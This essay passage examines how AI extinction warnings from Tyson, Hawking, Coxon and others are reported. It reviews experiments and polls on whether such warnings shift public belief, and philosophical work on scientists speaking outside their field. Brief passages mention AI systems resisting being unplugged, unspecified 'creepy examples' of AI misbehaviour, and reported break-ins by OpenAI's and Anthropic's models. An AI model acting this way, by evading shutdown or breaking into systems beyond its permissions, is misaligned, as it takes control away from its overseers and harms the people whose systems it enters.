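For balance, the Associated Press noted that some sceptics see AI companies' talk of a threat to humanity as a way to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon had denied that his posts were a "marketing stunt". The suspicion is reasonable when a chief executive gives the warning, but it applies much less to someone who has just resigned and is accusing the company of recklessness. A sceptic who doubted Coxon's forecast rather than his motives would have been more useful to readers.

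The Associated Press report also mentioned that two current Anthropic employees had agreed with Coxon, but it did not give their names or jobs. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, had replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Alignment science is research on making AI systems act as people intend, so Hubinger's job bears directly on the question. Readers of the Associated Press report would not have known that someone with such a job had agreed.

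On 17 September, TMZ stopped Tyson in New York and asked him about whistleblowers who said AI could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. He acknowledged the risk, but said people could use AI in many positive ways. He wanted guardrails on its "edge", and called on chief executives and world leaders to prevent a "mutual assured destruction scenario". TMZ summed this up as Tyson telling "doomsday worriers to slow their roll".

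TMZ introduced Tyson by name alone, without mentioning that he is an astrophysicist or why he would know about AI. It probably assumed that its readers had seen him on television. In the same article, it called Coxon an "ex-Anthropic employee" without saying what he did there. Readers therefore got a former AI researcher's estimate and an astrophysicist's reassurance side by side, with little help in deciding how much weight to give each. TMZ also added some alarm to the reassurance by following Tyson's first remarks with what it called "creepy examples" of AI misbehaviour from OpenAI.

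The Associated Press gave the speaker's credentials because it was covering a resignation, and the speaker's job was part of the news. TMZ left out Tyson's because it was asking him for a quick reaction as a famous man, but that doesn't make his opinion any easier to judge.

### What Tyson had said before

Tyson had sounded much less calm six months earlier, when he hosted a sold-out debate on AI on 17 March 2026. The American Museum of Natural History's *2026 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate* (2026) advertised it as covering subjects from scientific discovery to national security. Soares, one of the six panellists, had co-written a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. Two others were less worried. Cynthia Rush, a statistician at Columbia, said AI was "still math at the bottom" and that she found it hard to see it becoming so dangerous, at least in the short term. Eric Schmidt,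 the former head of Google, objected that Soares was assuming discoveries nobody had made yet.

At the end, Tyson sided with Soares. "That branch of AI is lethal," he said of AI that surpasses human intelligence. He wanted every country to sign a treaty against building it. He wanted to keep other kinds of AI, including AI that helps develop medicines, and expected much more of it to become part of everyday life by 2030.

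Tyson's position in September was much the same as in March. Both times he divided AI into a large useful part and a small part that might kill everyone. Guardrails could mean something weaker than a ban, but a short street interview is not good evidence that he had changed his mind. The reports differed mainly in framing. TechRadar built its report around the lethal part, which would make Tyson seem like an alarmist. TMZ built its headline around the useful part, so its readers would think he was telling alarmists to calm down, though it included both parts in the line below: "A.I. Is More Good Than Bad ... But The Bad Can Kill Us!!!"

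Tyson's earlier statements were different. In Motherboard's *Elon Musk on Superintelligent Robots*, he and the science presenter Bill Nye discussed Musk's fears and found them "a little out there". Nye asked what would happen if someone unplugged the machine. Tyson explained that people like Musk worried the machine would prevent this, and Nye replied that this seemed "like a solvable problem".

InformationWeek's *DOS Won't Hunt* reports that Tyson, at a technology conference called Rev 4, accepted that AI needed some checks and balances but dismissed the idea of mechanical overlords. The headline of Fox News' *Astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson warns AI could be 'nail in the coffin'* refers to the end of the internet, not of humanity. In that article, Tyson said that AI would of course replace jobs, but that it was a mistake to assume no new ones would follow.

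At some point, Tyson went from making light of superintelligence to wanting a worldwide ban on it. TechRadar did not mention the change. It treated his call for a ban as surprising because he is "better known for explaining black holes with a smile", and praised its clarity. His fame and unusual tone explain why the remark was news, but they are not reasons to believe it. An explanation of what changed his mind would have been more useful.

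According to the transcript, Tyson had interviewed Hinton for his podcast and had just spent an evening questioning six people who work on AI or study its effects. He told the audience that he had "been in computing for most of my life", by which he meant that he had long had access to computers and followed their progress. This is more contact with AI than many celebrities have, but far less than interactional expertise requires.

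TechRadar did not mention that Tyson had joined a class action against Anthropic, which he said had pirated about nine of his books to train its models. Tyson disclosed this at the start of the debate. The lawsuit does not make him wrong about superintelligence, but readers might have wanted to know about it.

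## Do the warnings change what the public believes?

People tend to be somewhat more worried about AI just after reading an extinction warning than before. It is much less clear whether a decade of such warnings has changed public opinion, or whether audiences care that a speaker is known for work in physics rather than AI.

Someone who read TMZ's interview with Tyson might have noticed the danger he mentioned without believing in it, or believed in it without knowing that he is an astrophysicist. Researchers therefore need separate evidence on what people notice, what they believe and how much the speaker matters, and their best evidence is about belief.

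### Who noticed?

Most people learn about distant dangers from what others say. In 1988 Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed a theory of how this works, called the social amplification of risk. News of a danger passes through reporters, scientists, campaigners and officials, and each can make it seem larger or smaller before passing it on. The public's reaction then has its own effects, such as new laws, higher insurance costs or a loss of trust in institutions, which can spread far beyond the original harm. For example, a leak at a nuclear plant that injures nobody may still stop other plants from being built.

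AI extinction is an unusual case for the theory because there has been no disaster to amplify. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Neri and Cozman, who applied the theory to Twitter messages about AI from 2007 to 2018. They found that the risks people linked to AI were mostly existential, and that this link became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014. They attributed this to experts' public statements, since no accident could explain it. They listed the founding of new institutes and a White House policy initiative among the later effects.

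The date fits Hawking's BBC interview in December 2014 and, almost as well, Musk's remarks that October. Bostrom's book had come out only a few months earlier, so the timing cannot show which of them mattered most. Neri and Cozman acknowledged that tracing the idea from person to person would require a further study of the user network.

Tweets are decent evidence that people noticed a warning, but poor evidence of what they believe about it. Someone who posts a Terminator joke about Hawking may think his warning is silly, and someone who read the BBC story and worried about it but posted nothing does not appear in the data. Twitter users were also never a representative sample of the public, and reporters and campaigners post far more than most people do.

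In December 2022, eight years after Hawking's interview, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to make such risks better known, asked 500 people to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century. Only about 7% mentioned AI. When the group asked 350 others in April 2023, a few weeks after the pause letter, still only about 12% did. The group suggested that news coverage of ChatGPT might explain the rise. Some of the rise may also be due to a difference in who was surveyed, since the first survey included Dutch people and the second covered only Americans.

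*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to mobilise the public, calls the one-sentence extinction statement the most successful attempt so far to get attention. But it finds little strong evidence that the public responded to the many warnings from authority figures.

For much of that time, the warnings were aimed mainly at elite institutions rather than the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy technology donors spent a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars urging these institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. Some campaigners now pay popular video makers to reach the public. One group, ControlAI, drew just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million.

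### Five headlines

The largest experiments on belief come from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists in Zurich. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they recruited 10,800 people online for three studies between February and June 2024, with different participants in each. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

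Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about present harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers started with real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of The New York Times, so that the three sets would differ in topic but not in style.

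Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the group that read about existential threats differed from the control group. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, a few will appear to be confirmed by chance, so they also calculated results that correct for this.

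| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Difference | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause present harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of present harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
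| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of present harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly no |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The headlines made AI seem slightly more dangerous. A difference of 0.28 on a five-point scale is equivalent to about one reader in four moving up one point and the rest not changing. Five headlines are also far less exposure than years of news.

Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that extinction warnings distract people from present harms, which is the complaint of Calo and other critics. Only one result clearly suggested distraction, the fall of 0.42 in the second study, and it did not recur in the larger third study. In the first study, people who read about extinction also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms. Participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they read.

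They also rated the two kinds of harm as about equally serious if they happened. That would be a strange answer from anyone picturing human extinction, which suggests that some participants did not take the questions very literally. The capability question was also flawed. It asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a problem, and Hoes and Gilardi later came to think that the first study's version mixed up likelihood and impact.

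In the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concluded that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". For individual readers that seems right. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people talk about AI in human terms, points out that the finding leaves open what happens inside institutions. A reader can worry about two risks at once, but a ministry or foundation that spends money on one has less for the other.

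### Longer texts and real news clips

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes tests of real articles and videos on ten groups of 50 Americans or Dutch people. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, then read or watched one item and estimated it again. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had a larger effect than articles.

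No group answered twice without seeing a warning in between. People who answer the same question again within minutes can guess what the researcher hopes to find, and some will answer accordingly, so the rise of nearly seven percentage points is probably larger than the warning's real effect.

One of the videos, a CNN clip with Hawking's name and warning in its title, did well. Most of the clip is an interview with James Barrat, the writer who knew the story of I. J. Good, so Hawking's reputation may not explain its success.

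In the follow-up of April 2023, a Time article by Yudkowsky raised the average estimate by 11 points. Another Time article, by the AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy and the Existential Risk Observatory's director, Otto Barten, raised it by about four, among the smallest effects. The Observatory thought that trusted outlets had more influence, and its results give that view some support. But the articles differed in text, author and length, so the results don't show whether readers responded to Yudkowsky or to what he wrote.

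A more recent experiment gives a mixed result. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes opinions, and found little sign that it does. To check that reading could change opinions at all, they gave another group a "Doomsday" packet of three texts about catastrophic risks, including a news story on Hinton's warning. They analysed the answers of 97 Americans who passed a reading test.

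These readers finished with a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The data were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions of AI's effect had changed than if they had not, and 37 times more probable for confidence in safety testing. The result was inconclusive for the belief that people might lose control of AI, which was the belief closest to the packet's subject. This may be partly because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about control before and after the reading, which makes a change harder to detect. Another possible reason is that frightening texts worsen people's opinion of AI in general more than they persuade them of a particular disaster.

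### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Soares gave a public talk at Harvard about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches in Harvard's physics department, then raised objections and asked him questions for 35 minutes before the audience could ask theirs. About 180 people came, and 89 of them filled in the same anonymous survey before and after.

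Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report that the audience's average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent, severe loss of human power rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% after it. Respondents were told to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded. Of the 89 people in the audience, 54 gave the same answer both times. How the others' answers changed depended on how much they had already heard about the subject.

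| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Same | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 points |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 points |

The remaining person had heard nothing about the subject and raised their estimate. Newcomers and people who already knew the subject had given similar estimates before the talk, so the gap between them opened during the evening. Newcomers also became more confident in their answers.

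The self-described experts provide the weakest evidence, because only two of them changed their answers. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts could better appreciate the objections raised on stage. One was that language models learn from human writing and so might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. Experts may also have already heard most of the arguments, which would explain why the other eight did not change their answers.

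This audience was very different from the public. Its members had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their typical estimate of the risk before Soares spoke was about 50%. The median answer to a similar question among AI researchers in 2023 was 5%. Soares was also one of the two people who reported the result, which was a test of his own persuasiveness. The study is useful mainly as a hint that warnings work best on people who have not heard them before. If so, each new warning should have less effect as the idea becomes familiar.

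### Oppenheimer and Pravda

None of these studies attributed the same text to different speakers. Hovland and Weiss did so in the classic 1951 experiment *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*. They gave Yale history students a booklet of four articles on topics of the day, each with its supposed source named at the end. Some students read an article attributed to a source they trusted, while others read the same article attributed to one they distrusted. The students had given their opinions in a survey five days earlier, and Hovland came to the class as a guest lecturer so that they would not connect the experiment with the survey.

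Students read one article about whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. Some were told it was by the atomic bomb physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, and others that it was from the Soviet newspaper Pravda. About 94% of the class trusted Oppenheimer and 1% trusted Pravda. The share of students who moved towards the article's view, minus the share who moved away, was 36 percentage points for those given Oppenheimer's name and zero for those given Pravda's.

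Across all four topics, the figures were 23% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. On the future of cinemas, however, a film-gossip columnist whom few students trusted changed slightly more minds than Fortune magazine did. The source's name affected whether students accepted an argument, but they learned the facts in the articles equally well from either kind of source.

Four weeks later, trusted sources had lost nearly half of their effect and distrusted ones had gained, leaving the two almost level at about 12% and 14% respectively. Hovland and Weiss thought that students still remembered some of the argument but no longer connected it with the person who made it. If the same happens with AI, Hawking's name may have helped people accept his warning in 2014 but done little for it by the new year. However, reporters kept repeating his name along with the quotation, which may have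 helped people keep connecting the two.

The main results come from only 61 students, but the choice of sources is a bigger limitation. Pravda was an enemy government's newspaper, so the experiment mostly compares an honest source with one suspected of lying. It had no version without a named source, so Hovland and Weiss could not tell whether Oppenheimer's name had made the article more convincing or Pravda's had made it less so. Oppenheimer was also a nuclear physicist writing about nuclear power, so the experiment offers little evidence of how much a physicist's reputation helps when he talks about AI.

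### Do readers care about a speaker's field?

The warnings do change what the public believes when people are told the scientist's field. For *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, Van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025) wrote short news articles in which one scientist made a claim and a second scientist of the same rank called it debatable. The second scientist sometimes worked in the relevant field and sometimes in another. In one article about animals, the critic was either an evolutionary ecologist or a microbiologist.

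In all three experiments, each with just over 100 people, criticism reduced belief in the claim more when the critic came from the relevant field, but only by 0.3 to 0.65 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The critic's field had a much larger effect on trust in the critic, which was measured only in the third experiment. Participants rated critics from the relevant field 5.5 out of 10 and critics from other fields 3.4. So people can trust a speaker much less for being outside their field and still be influenced almost as much by the speaker's opinion.

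Participants paid less attention to vested interests. Outside the student sample, a critic's financial or personal stake generally made no difference to how much people believed the original claim. If this also holds for the heads of AI companies, their stake in the industry would generally not change how much their statements influence the public.

Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker (2026), in *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople's judgments of expertise*, also found that people respect relevant training. They showed 498 people biographies of invented experts on subjects such as nutrition, homelessness and investing. A degree in a relevant subject raised trust by about half a standard deviation, a fairly large effect. A large social media following raised it by less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

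The researchers then told 1,776 people about the author of a best-selling book on abortion. They described the author as having either a medical degree and long research experience or an engineering degree and less experience. Participants trusted the doctor more, but whether the author agreed with them mattered more than twice as much as the author's credentials. They trusted an engineer who shared their view more than a doctor who did not.

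Abortion divides Americans much more sharply than AI does, so whether listeners already agree with the expert may matter less for an extinction warning. But the result suggests that when Rees or Tyson speaks about AI, listeners who already fear it may accept an astronomer as a sound authority, while those who don't may question his expertise. Güngör and colleagues and van Antwerpen and colleagues both stated each expert's field, whereas TMZ did not state Tyson's.

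The closest experiment about AI itself found that the source of a message hardly mattered. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. A control group read no message, and the other four read a positive or a negative message about AI's effect on the environment, credited to either a scientist or a news outlet. On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative message lowered people's opinion of that effect by 28 points when it came from the scientist and by 30 when it came from the news outlet. The source made a clear difference to only one of the outcomes measured, whether people would like a fridge with AI in it.

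That experiment compared a scientist with a journalist, but most people probably assume that a journalist writing about energy use got the figures from a scientist. It did not compare scientists from different fields, and it concerned electricity rather than extinction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, randomly assigned passages on AI and technological risk by different writers, including Russell and the computer scientist Bill Joy. But each writer came with a different passage, so the design cannot separate the effect of the writer from that of the passage, and the respondents were specialists rather than the general public.

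None of these experiments shows what happens when the same extinction warning comes from people in different fields. The evidence therefore leaves open whether Hawking's fame made his warning more persuasive, whether people discounted it because he was a physicist, or whether they would have reacted the same way to an anonymous warning.

### The missing experiment

A simple experiment would settle this. Researchers would write one short warning and randomly assign people to see it credited to a physicist, an AI researcher, the head of an AI company or nobody. Everyone would then answer the same questions about AI, none of which would mention the speaker.

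Comparing responses to the physicist's warning with responses to the same warning from no named source would show what a scientist's name adds, and comparing the physicist with the AI researcher would show whether the scientist's field matters. Results for the company head would be harder to interpret, because readers may think he knows more than the others and also has more to gain.

Researchers could test whether a speaker's expertise affects what the public believes without inventing a quotation. Rees, Bengio and Altman all signed the extinction statement of 2023, so a study could truthfully show the same sentence with any of their names under it. The three men are not equally famous, so other groups should see only a job description, such as "an astronomer" or "an AI researcher", to avoid mistaking an effect of fame for an effect of expertise.

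The obstacle is size. Suppose that half of the people who read the anonymous version agree that AI could end humanity, and that a physicist's name would raise this by five percentage points. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists, while accepting a 5% risk of seeing one that does not. The number of people needed for each version is then roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,570.

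The first two numbers come from the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The 0.5s represent evenly split opinion, and the 0.05 is the five-point difference. Testing four versions would take about 6,300 people. Comparing every version with every other takes six tests, and correcting for that raises the total to about 9,700, still fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. By the same formula, a study with two groups of 50, the size the Existential Risk Observatory used, could reliably detect only a difference of about 28 points or more.

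The number of participants needed grows with the square of the precision, so detecting a two-point difference would take about 9,800 people for each version. A study of ordinary size that found no difference would therefore rule out a large effect of the speaker's field but not a small one. The experiment should also question people again after a month, since Hovland and Weiss found that the advantage of a trusted source disappeared in that time.

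### What the polls add

Polls, unlike experiments, cover the whole public and run for years. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, based on surveys from 2024, found that 51% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share was about 40% in 2021 and 2022 and roughly half in 2023.

The warnings may not explain the rise. It came in the year of the pause letter, the extinction statement and Hinton's departure from Google, but that was also the first full year of ChatGPT. And the share hardly changed between 2023 and 2024.

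Many people also worried about harms other than extinction, which they could have thought of without a physicist's warning. In Pew's survey, 66% were very or extremely concerned about AI giving people inaccurate information, 57% about a loss of human connection and 56% about lost jobs.

AI experts were much calmer. Only 15% were more concerned than excited, and 25% were highly worried about job losses. Part of the gap is understandable, since 76% of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. The two groups were equally worried about bias, at 55%.

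Brauner and colleagues found a similar gap when they asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate imagined developments, from AI creating many jobs to AI regarding humans as a threat. The experts generally rated the developments as more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. The public would be less worried if it had absorbed the average opinion of people who work on AI. The AI researchers it hears warning of extinction are not a representative sample of their field.

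Answers about extinction depend heavily on how pollsters ask. In April 2023, about 12% of the Existential Risk Observatory's participants named AI unprompted when listing possible causes of extinction. Three months later, Kestin and Soares note, 70% of American voters in a YouGov poll agreed with the extinction statement when shown it. The 58-point gap does not show an equal rise in concern, because agreeing that a frightening thing should be a priority is much easier than having it in mind on an ordinary day. In 2024, about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement.

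Rising public concern about AI may have several causes besides the warnings. Hundreds of millions of people now use AI products and see their mistakes, although it is unclear whether this makes them more or less worried. Brauner and colleagues cite one study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT thought AI riskier, and another in which people more familiar with AI trusted it more. Workers also hear about layoffs, and since the summer of 2026 there have been real incidents to report, such as the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. In 2019, Neri and Cozman could say that experts' words, rather than accidents, had shaped the public's idea of the risk. A researcher who repeated their study today would have to separate the effects of the two.

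A poll that happened to be running when a warning came out could measure its effect better than a yearly poll. People interviewed the day before Coxon's resignation posts in September 2026 could not have seen them, so comparing their answers with those given the day after would come fairly close to an experiment on a real audience.

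## How much weight should a scientist's view carry outside their field?

People trust scientists much less when they comment outside their own field, but van Antwerpen and colleagues found that such comments still sway people almost as much as comments within it. Philosophers have debated how much influence these comments should have. An outside scientist's view usually deserves some weight, but how much depends on which part of the claim the scientist has studied and whether they worked it out for themselves.

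### Pauling's vitamins

Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace, and Goodell's panel counted him among America's most visible scientists. He claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Medical researchers tested high doses and did not find these benefits. Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science. Vitamin manufacturers funded his campaign and made fortunes.

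In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne defines trespassers as people who are competent to judge in one field but pass judgement in another where they lack that competence. He uses Pauling as a leading example. Another is Neil deGrasse Tyson, who called philosophy useless.

Ballantyne starts from the premise that an expert needs enough of the relevant evidence and enough skill to interpret it. A scientist from another field may lack either or both. A physicist, for example, may never have read the research on how AI systems pursue goals, or may have read it but be unable to tell a careful experiment from a poor one.

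Many questions also need evidence from several fields. Researchers need palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography to explain the mass extinction that killed the dinosaurs. Ballantyne calls such questions hybridized, and thinks they lead many ordinary researchers to trespass on other fields without noticing.

Suppose a scientist answers a hybridized question and then realises that another field has relevant evidence she has not seen. She has learned that she answered in an unreliable way, even though she has learned nothing new about the question itself. Similarly, a cook who finds out that her thermometer is faulty has reason to doubt that the roast is done. Ballantyne concludes that the scientist should become less confident, unless she has a good reason to think the missing evidence doesn't matter, but he does not work out how much less. He objects only to her holding a confident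 answer, not to her investigating the question.

Trespassers often cannot tell that they need this advice. Ballantyne cites the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that people who know little about a subject tend not to realise it, because they would need the knowledge they lack to spot their mistakes. The original experiments tested students on logic, grammar and humour, so they are only indirect evidence about Nobel laureates. Still, they give readers some reason not to treat a trespasser's confidence as a sign of knowledge.

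### Seitz on tobacco and climate

Frederick Seitz ventured outside his field on more dangerous subjects than vitamins. Slichter (2010), in *Frederick Seitz*, calls him one of the founders of condensed matter physics, which includes the study of solids. He was also president of the US National Academy of Sciences. From the late 1970s he helped the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds choose which medical research to fund. He later disputed the evidence that second-hand smoke is dangerous and that people are warming the climate.

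In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) mentions Seitz as an ally of the "merchants of doubt", people who knowingly spread a false account of climate science. A reader who checked Seitz's credentials would have found them excellent, but might not have noticed that they were in another subject.

Seitz is a less clear example of trespassing than Pauling, because the tobacco money would have been a reason to doubt him even if he had been a lung specialist. His training in physics was also quite relevant to how carbon dioxide traps heat, though hardly relevant to how smoke causes disease.

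### Three weak excuses

One of three defences Ballantyne considers for a trespasser is that the other field has nothing useful to contribute. This is fair when an astronomer dismisses astrology, but people are quick to dismiss research they do not do. Ballantyne says many philosophers from other specialities have told him that a famous problem in his own, the theory of knowledge, was "a complete waste of time".

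A trespasser might also claim that evidence from their own field settles the question. Ballantyne replies that the trespasser would then have to explain why informed people are still arguing about it.

He expects the most common defence to be that skills carry over, so that someone who reasons well about black holes will reason well about AI. Psychologists have studied this as "transfer". In a 1908 experiment, which other researchers repeated in 1941, boys shot at an underwater target. Those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the target's depth changed, but the new task was very similar to the old one. In another study, experimenters told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. About three-quarters gave a number. One child who had answered 36 explained that adding was what you did in problems like this.

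Samuel Wineburg's study of historians is closer to Hawking's situation. He gave professional historians and high school students conflicting documents about a battle in the American Revolution. Specialists in American history did best, but historians of other places and periods still did better than the students. Ballantyne uses the result to argue for modesty, since the historians' skills became less useful further from their own specialties. But the non-specialists' advantage over the students is also a reason not to ignore outsiders altogether.

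Even skills that transfer perfectly to another field don't supply the evidence an expert lacks there. Ballantyne therefore recommends learning the other field or keeping to narrower claims. The philosopher Al Mele, for example, learned neuroscience when neuroscientists claimed to have shown that free will is an illusion. An expert may also make a conditional claim, such as "if AI researchers are right about this, then that follows". Another option is to work with someone from the other field who can test the answer.

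By this standard, Hawking did better writing with the AI researcher Russell in May 2014 than in his BBC interview that December. But Ballantyne admits that outsiders may struggle to tell whether a collaborator is representative. Russell, for example, was more worried than several of the AI researchers AFP interviewed that year.

### What exactly is wrong with it?

Ballantyne mainly explains what is wrong with people who realise they are trespassing and stay confident. DiPaolo (2021), in *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?*, also wants to explain what is wrong with those who never notice. He argues that trespassers abuse their authority as experts and neglect how vulnerable non-experts are to it. On this view, a physicist who speculates about AI to colleagues at dinner does little wrong, since they know how much weight to give his opinion. If he says the same thing on television, viewers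 may believe him because he is a great physicist.

A scientist speaking outside his field could say he was speaking only as a concerned citizen, as Goodell recommended. But *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022) argues that this disclaimer is not enough for an expert witness in court. It may be even less useful in the news, where an editor can cut it. DiPaolo's account is a good guide to which scientists to blame for misusing their authority, but readers still have to decide whether those scientists might be right.

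Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think that trespassers have the necessary skills and evidence more often than most philosophers allow. But they almost always lack a sense of whom to defer to and how much, which comes from long experience in a field. A clever physicist could read the main papers on AI safety in a few months and probably still not know which results specialists quietly discount or which objections they consider serious. This knowledge is close to what Collins and Evans call interactional expertise.

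The economist Noah Smith is more hostile to the idea of epistemic trespassing. In Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, he says that the people inside a field usually decide its borders by accepting one another as experts, and he thinks they sometimes claim authority they have not earned. His examples of such "squatting" are string theorists who kept promising that their theory was testable, and a school of economists who won Nobel Prizes for models that bore little resemblance to the economy.

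Smith also lists benefits of trespassing that Ballantyne leaves out. Outsiders bring new ideas, feel less pressure to agree and can force insiders to improve. In one study, researchers asked roofers, carpenters and inline skaters how to get people to wear uncomfortable safety gear. Each group thought of more original solutions for the other groups than for its own. *Friend or Foe?* (2024) similarly argues that some important scientific discoveries depended on trespassers.

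Both sides rely on selected examples, and neither counts how often scientists are right outside their field. The critics of string theory and economics whom Smith cites mostly came from neighbouring specialities, so they had strayed much less far than Hawking had. Smith's best evidence concerns new ideas, which insiders can test before anyone relies on them. A physicist's original argument about another field can therefore deserve a hearing even when his opinion alone deserves little trust.

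Smith's question about borders is worth asking about AI. In 2014 most AI researchers worked on making systems more capable, and Hawking and his co-authors complained that hardly anyone was seriously researching the long-term danger. An expert on building AI was not necessarily an expert on whether people could control it. The few who studied control might have been squatters themselves, since they largely judged one another's work.

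### Hawking's warning, step by step

The warning Hawking gave the BBC has at least three steps, and physicists know much more about one of them than about the others.

| Step | Who has evidence | What a physicist can add |
|---|---|---|
| People can build machines that match human intelligence | AI researchers, neuroscientists, physicists | Whether any law of physics forbids it |
| The machines would improve themselves ever faster | AI researchers, chip engineers, economists who study innovation | Physical limits on computing |
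| People could not compete | AI safety researchers, security specialists, biologists, historians, political scientists | Very little |

Hawking had authority on the physics, but the physics doesn't settle whether anyone knows how to build such a machine. The abilities of existing AI systems are better evidence on that question, and AI researchers are the people who measure them.

A researcher judging whether machines would keep speeding up their own improvement needs to know how much AI already helps with AI research and whether each advance makes the next easier or harder. Staff at AI companies, such as those who signed the July 2026 warning, can see part of the answer in their own work. Economists can compare AI with other industries where progress became more expensive.

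The claim that people could not compete rests on the biological fact that evolution is slow. But in recent centuries people have adapted mostly through tools, laws and institutions. Whether those would be quick enough is a question outside physics, and biologists could answer only part of it.

Hawking also left out a step, because a species can lose a competition without dying out. Horses could not compete with tractors, but people kept some horses. What happened to people would depend on what the machines were trying to do and whether anybody could stop them. These questions fall within AI safety research, and most of the disagreement is about them.

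Authority on a single step of an argument may be worth little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 95% chance that human-level machines are possible, a 50% chance that they would then improve themselves rapidly, and a 20% chance that people would then die out. The chance of all three is 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 9.5%. If a physicist removed all doubt that the machines are possible, that chance would rise only to 10%.

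### Does any field own the question?

Perhaps nobody is an expert on human extinction, in which case Hawking was no further outside his field than anyone else would be. *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic* makes a related argument about COVID-19. It argues that experts in other fields should normally defer to specialists on subjects such as vaccination, but that the pandemic was so urgent and unusual that conduct that would be irresponsible on vaccination "may be obligatory" on the coronavirus. AI is also new, and it is urgent if the warnings are right.

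No technology has ever wiped out humanity, so no one has learned from experience how to predict it. But some speakers know far more than others about parts of the question. Russell knows more than Hawking did about how AI systems pursue goals, and a virologist knows more than either about whether a designed virus could kill everyone.

Ballantyne says that researchers who tackle problems such as epidemics and nuclear arms control should presume that they lack what they need to answer confidently. If the question of AI extinction belongs to no single field, the same would go for anyone who is sure that AI will or won't end humanity.

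The lack of a settled method also makes mistakes harder to catch. In *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf*, Ballantyne and Dunning describe a survey about subjects such as vaccines and climate change. Respondents who knew little about scientific method tended to distrust scientists because they believed scientists can say whatever they like. That belief is wrong on those subjects, where evidence limits what scientists can credibly claim, but it is closer to the truth on extinction. Even if humanity survives, a forecast that put the chance of extinction at 10% may have been reasonable.

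### AI researchers and sceptics

AI researchers also go outside their field when they predict what their technology will do to society. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Five years later, hospitals still needed radiologists and were training more. Hinton knew a great deal about how well neural networks could read scans, but much less about the rest of a radiologist's job or how hospitals decide whom to employ.

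Parts of his extinction warnings also go beyond his field. He is an authority on how neural networks learn, but he depends on biologists when he talks about designed viruses.

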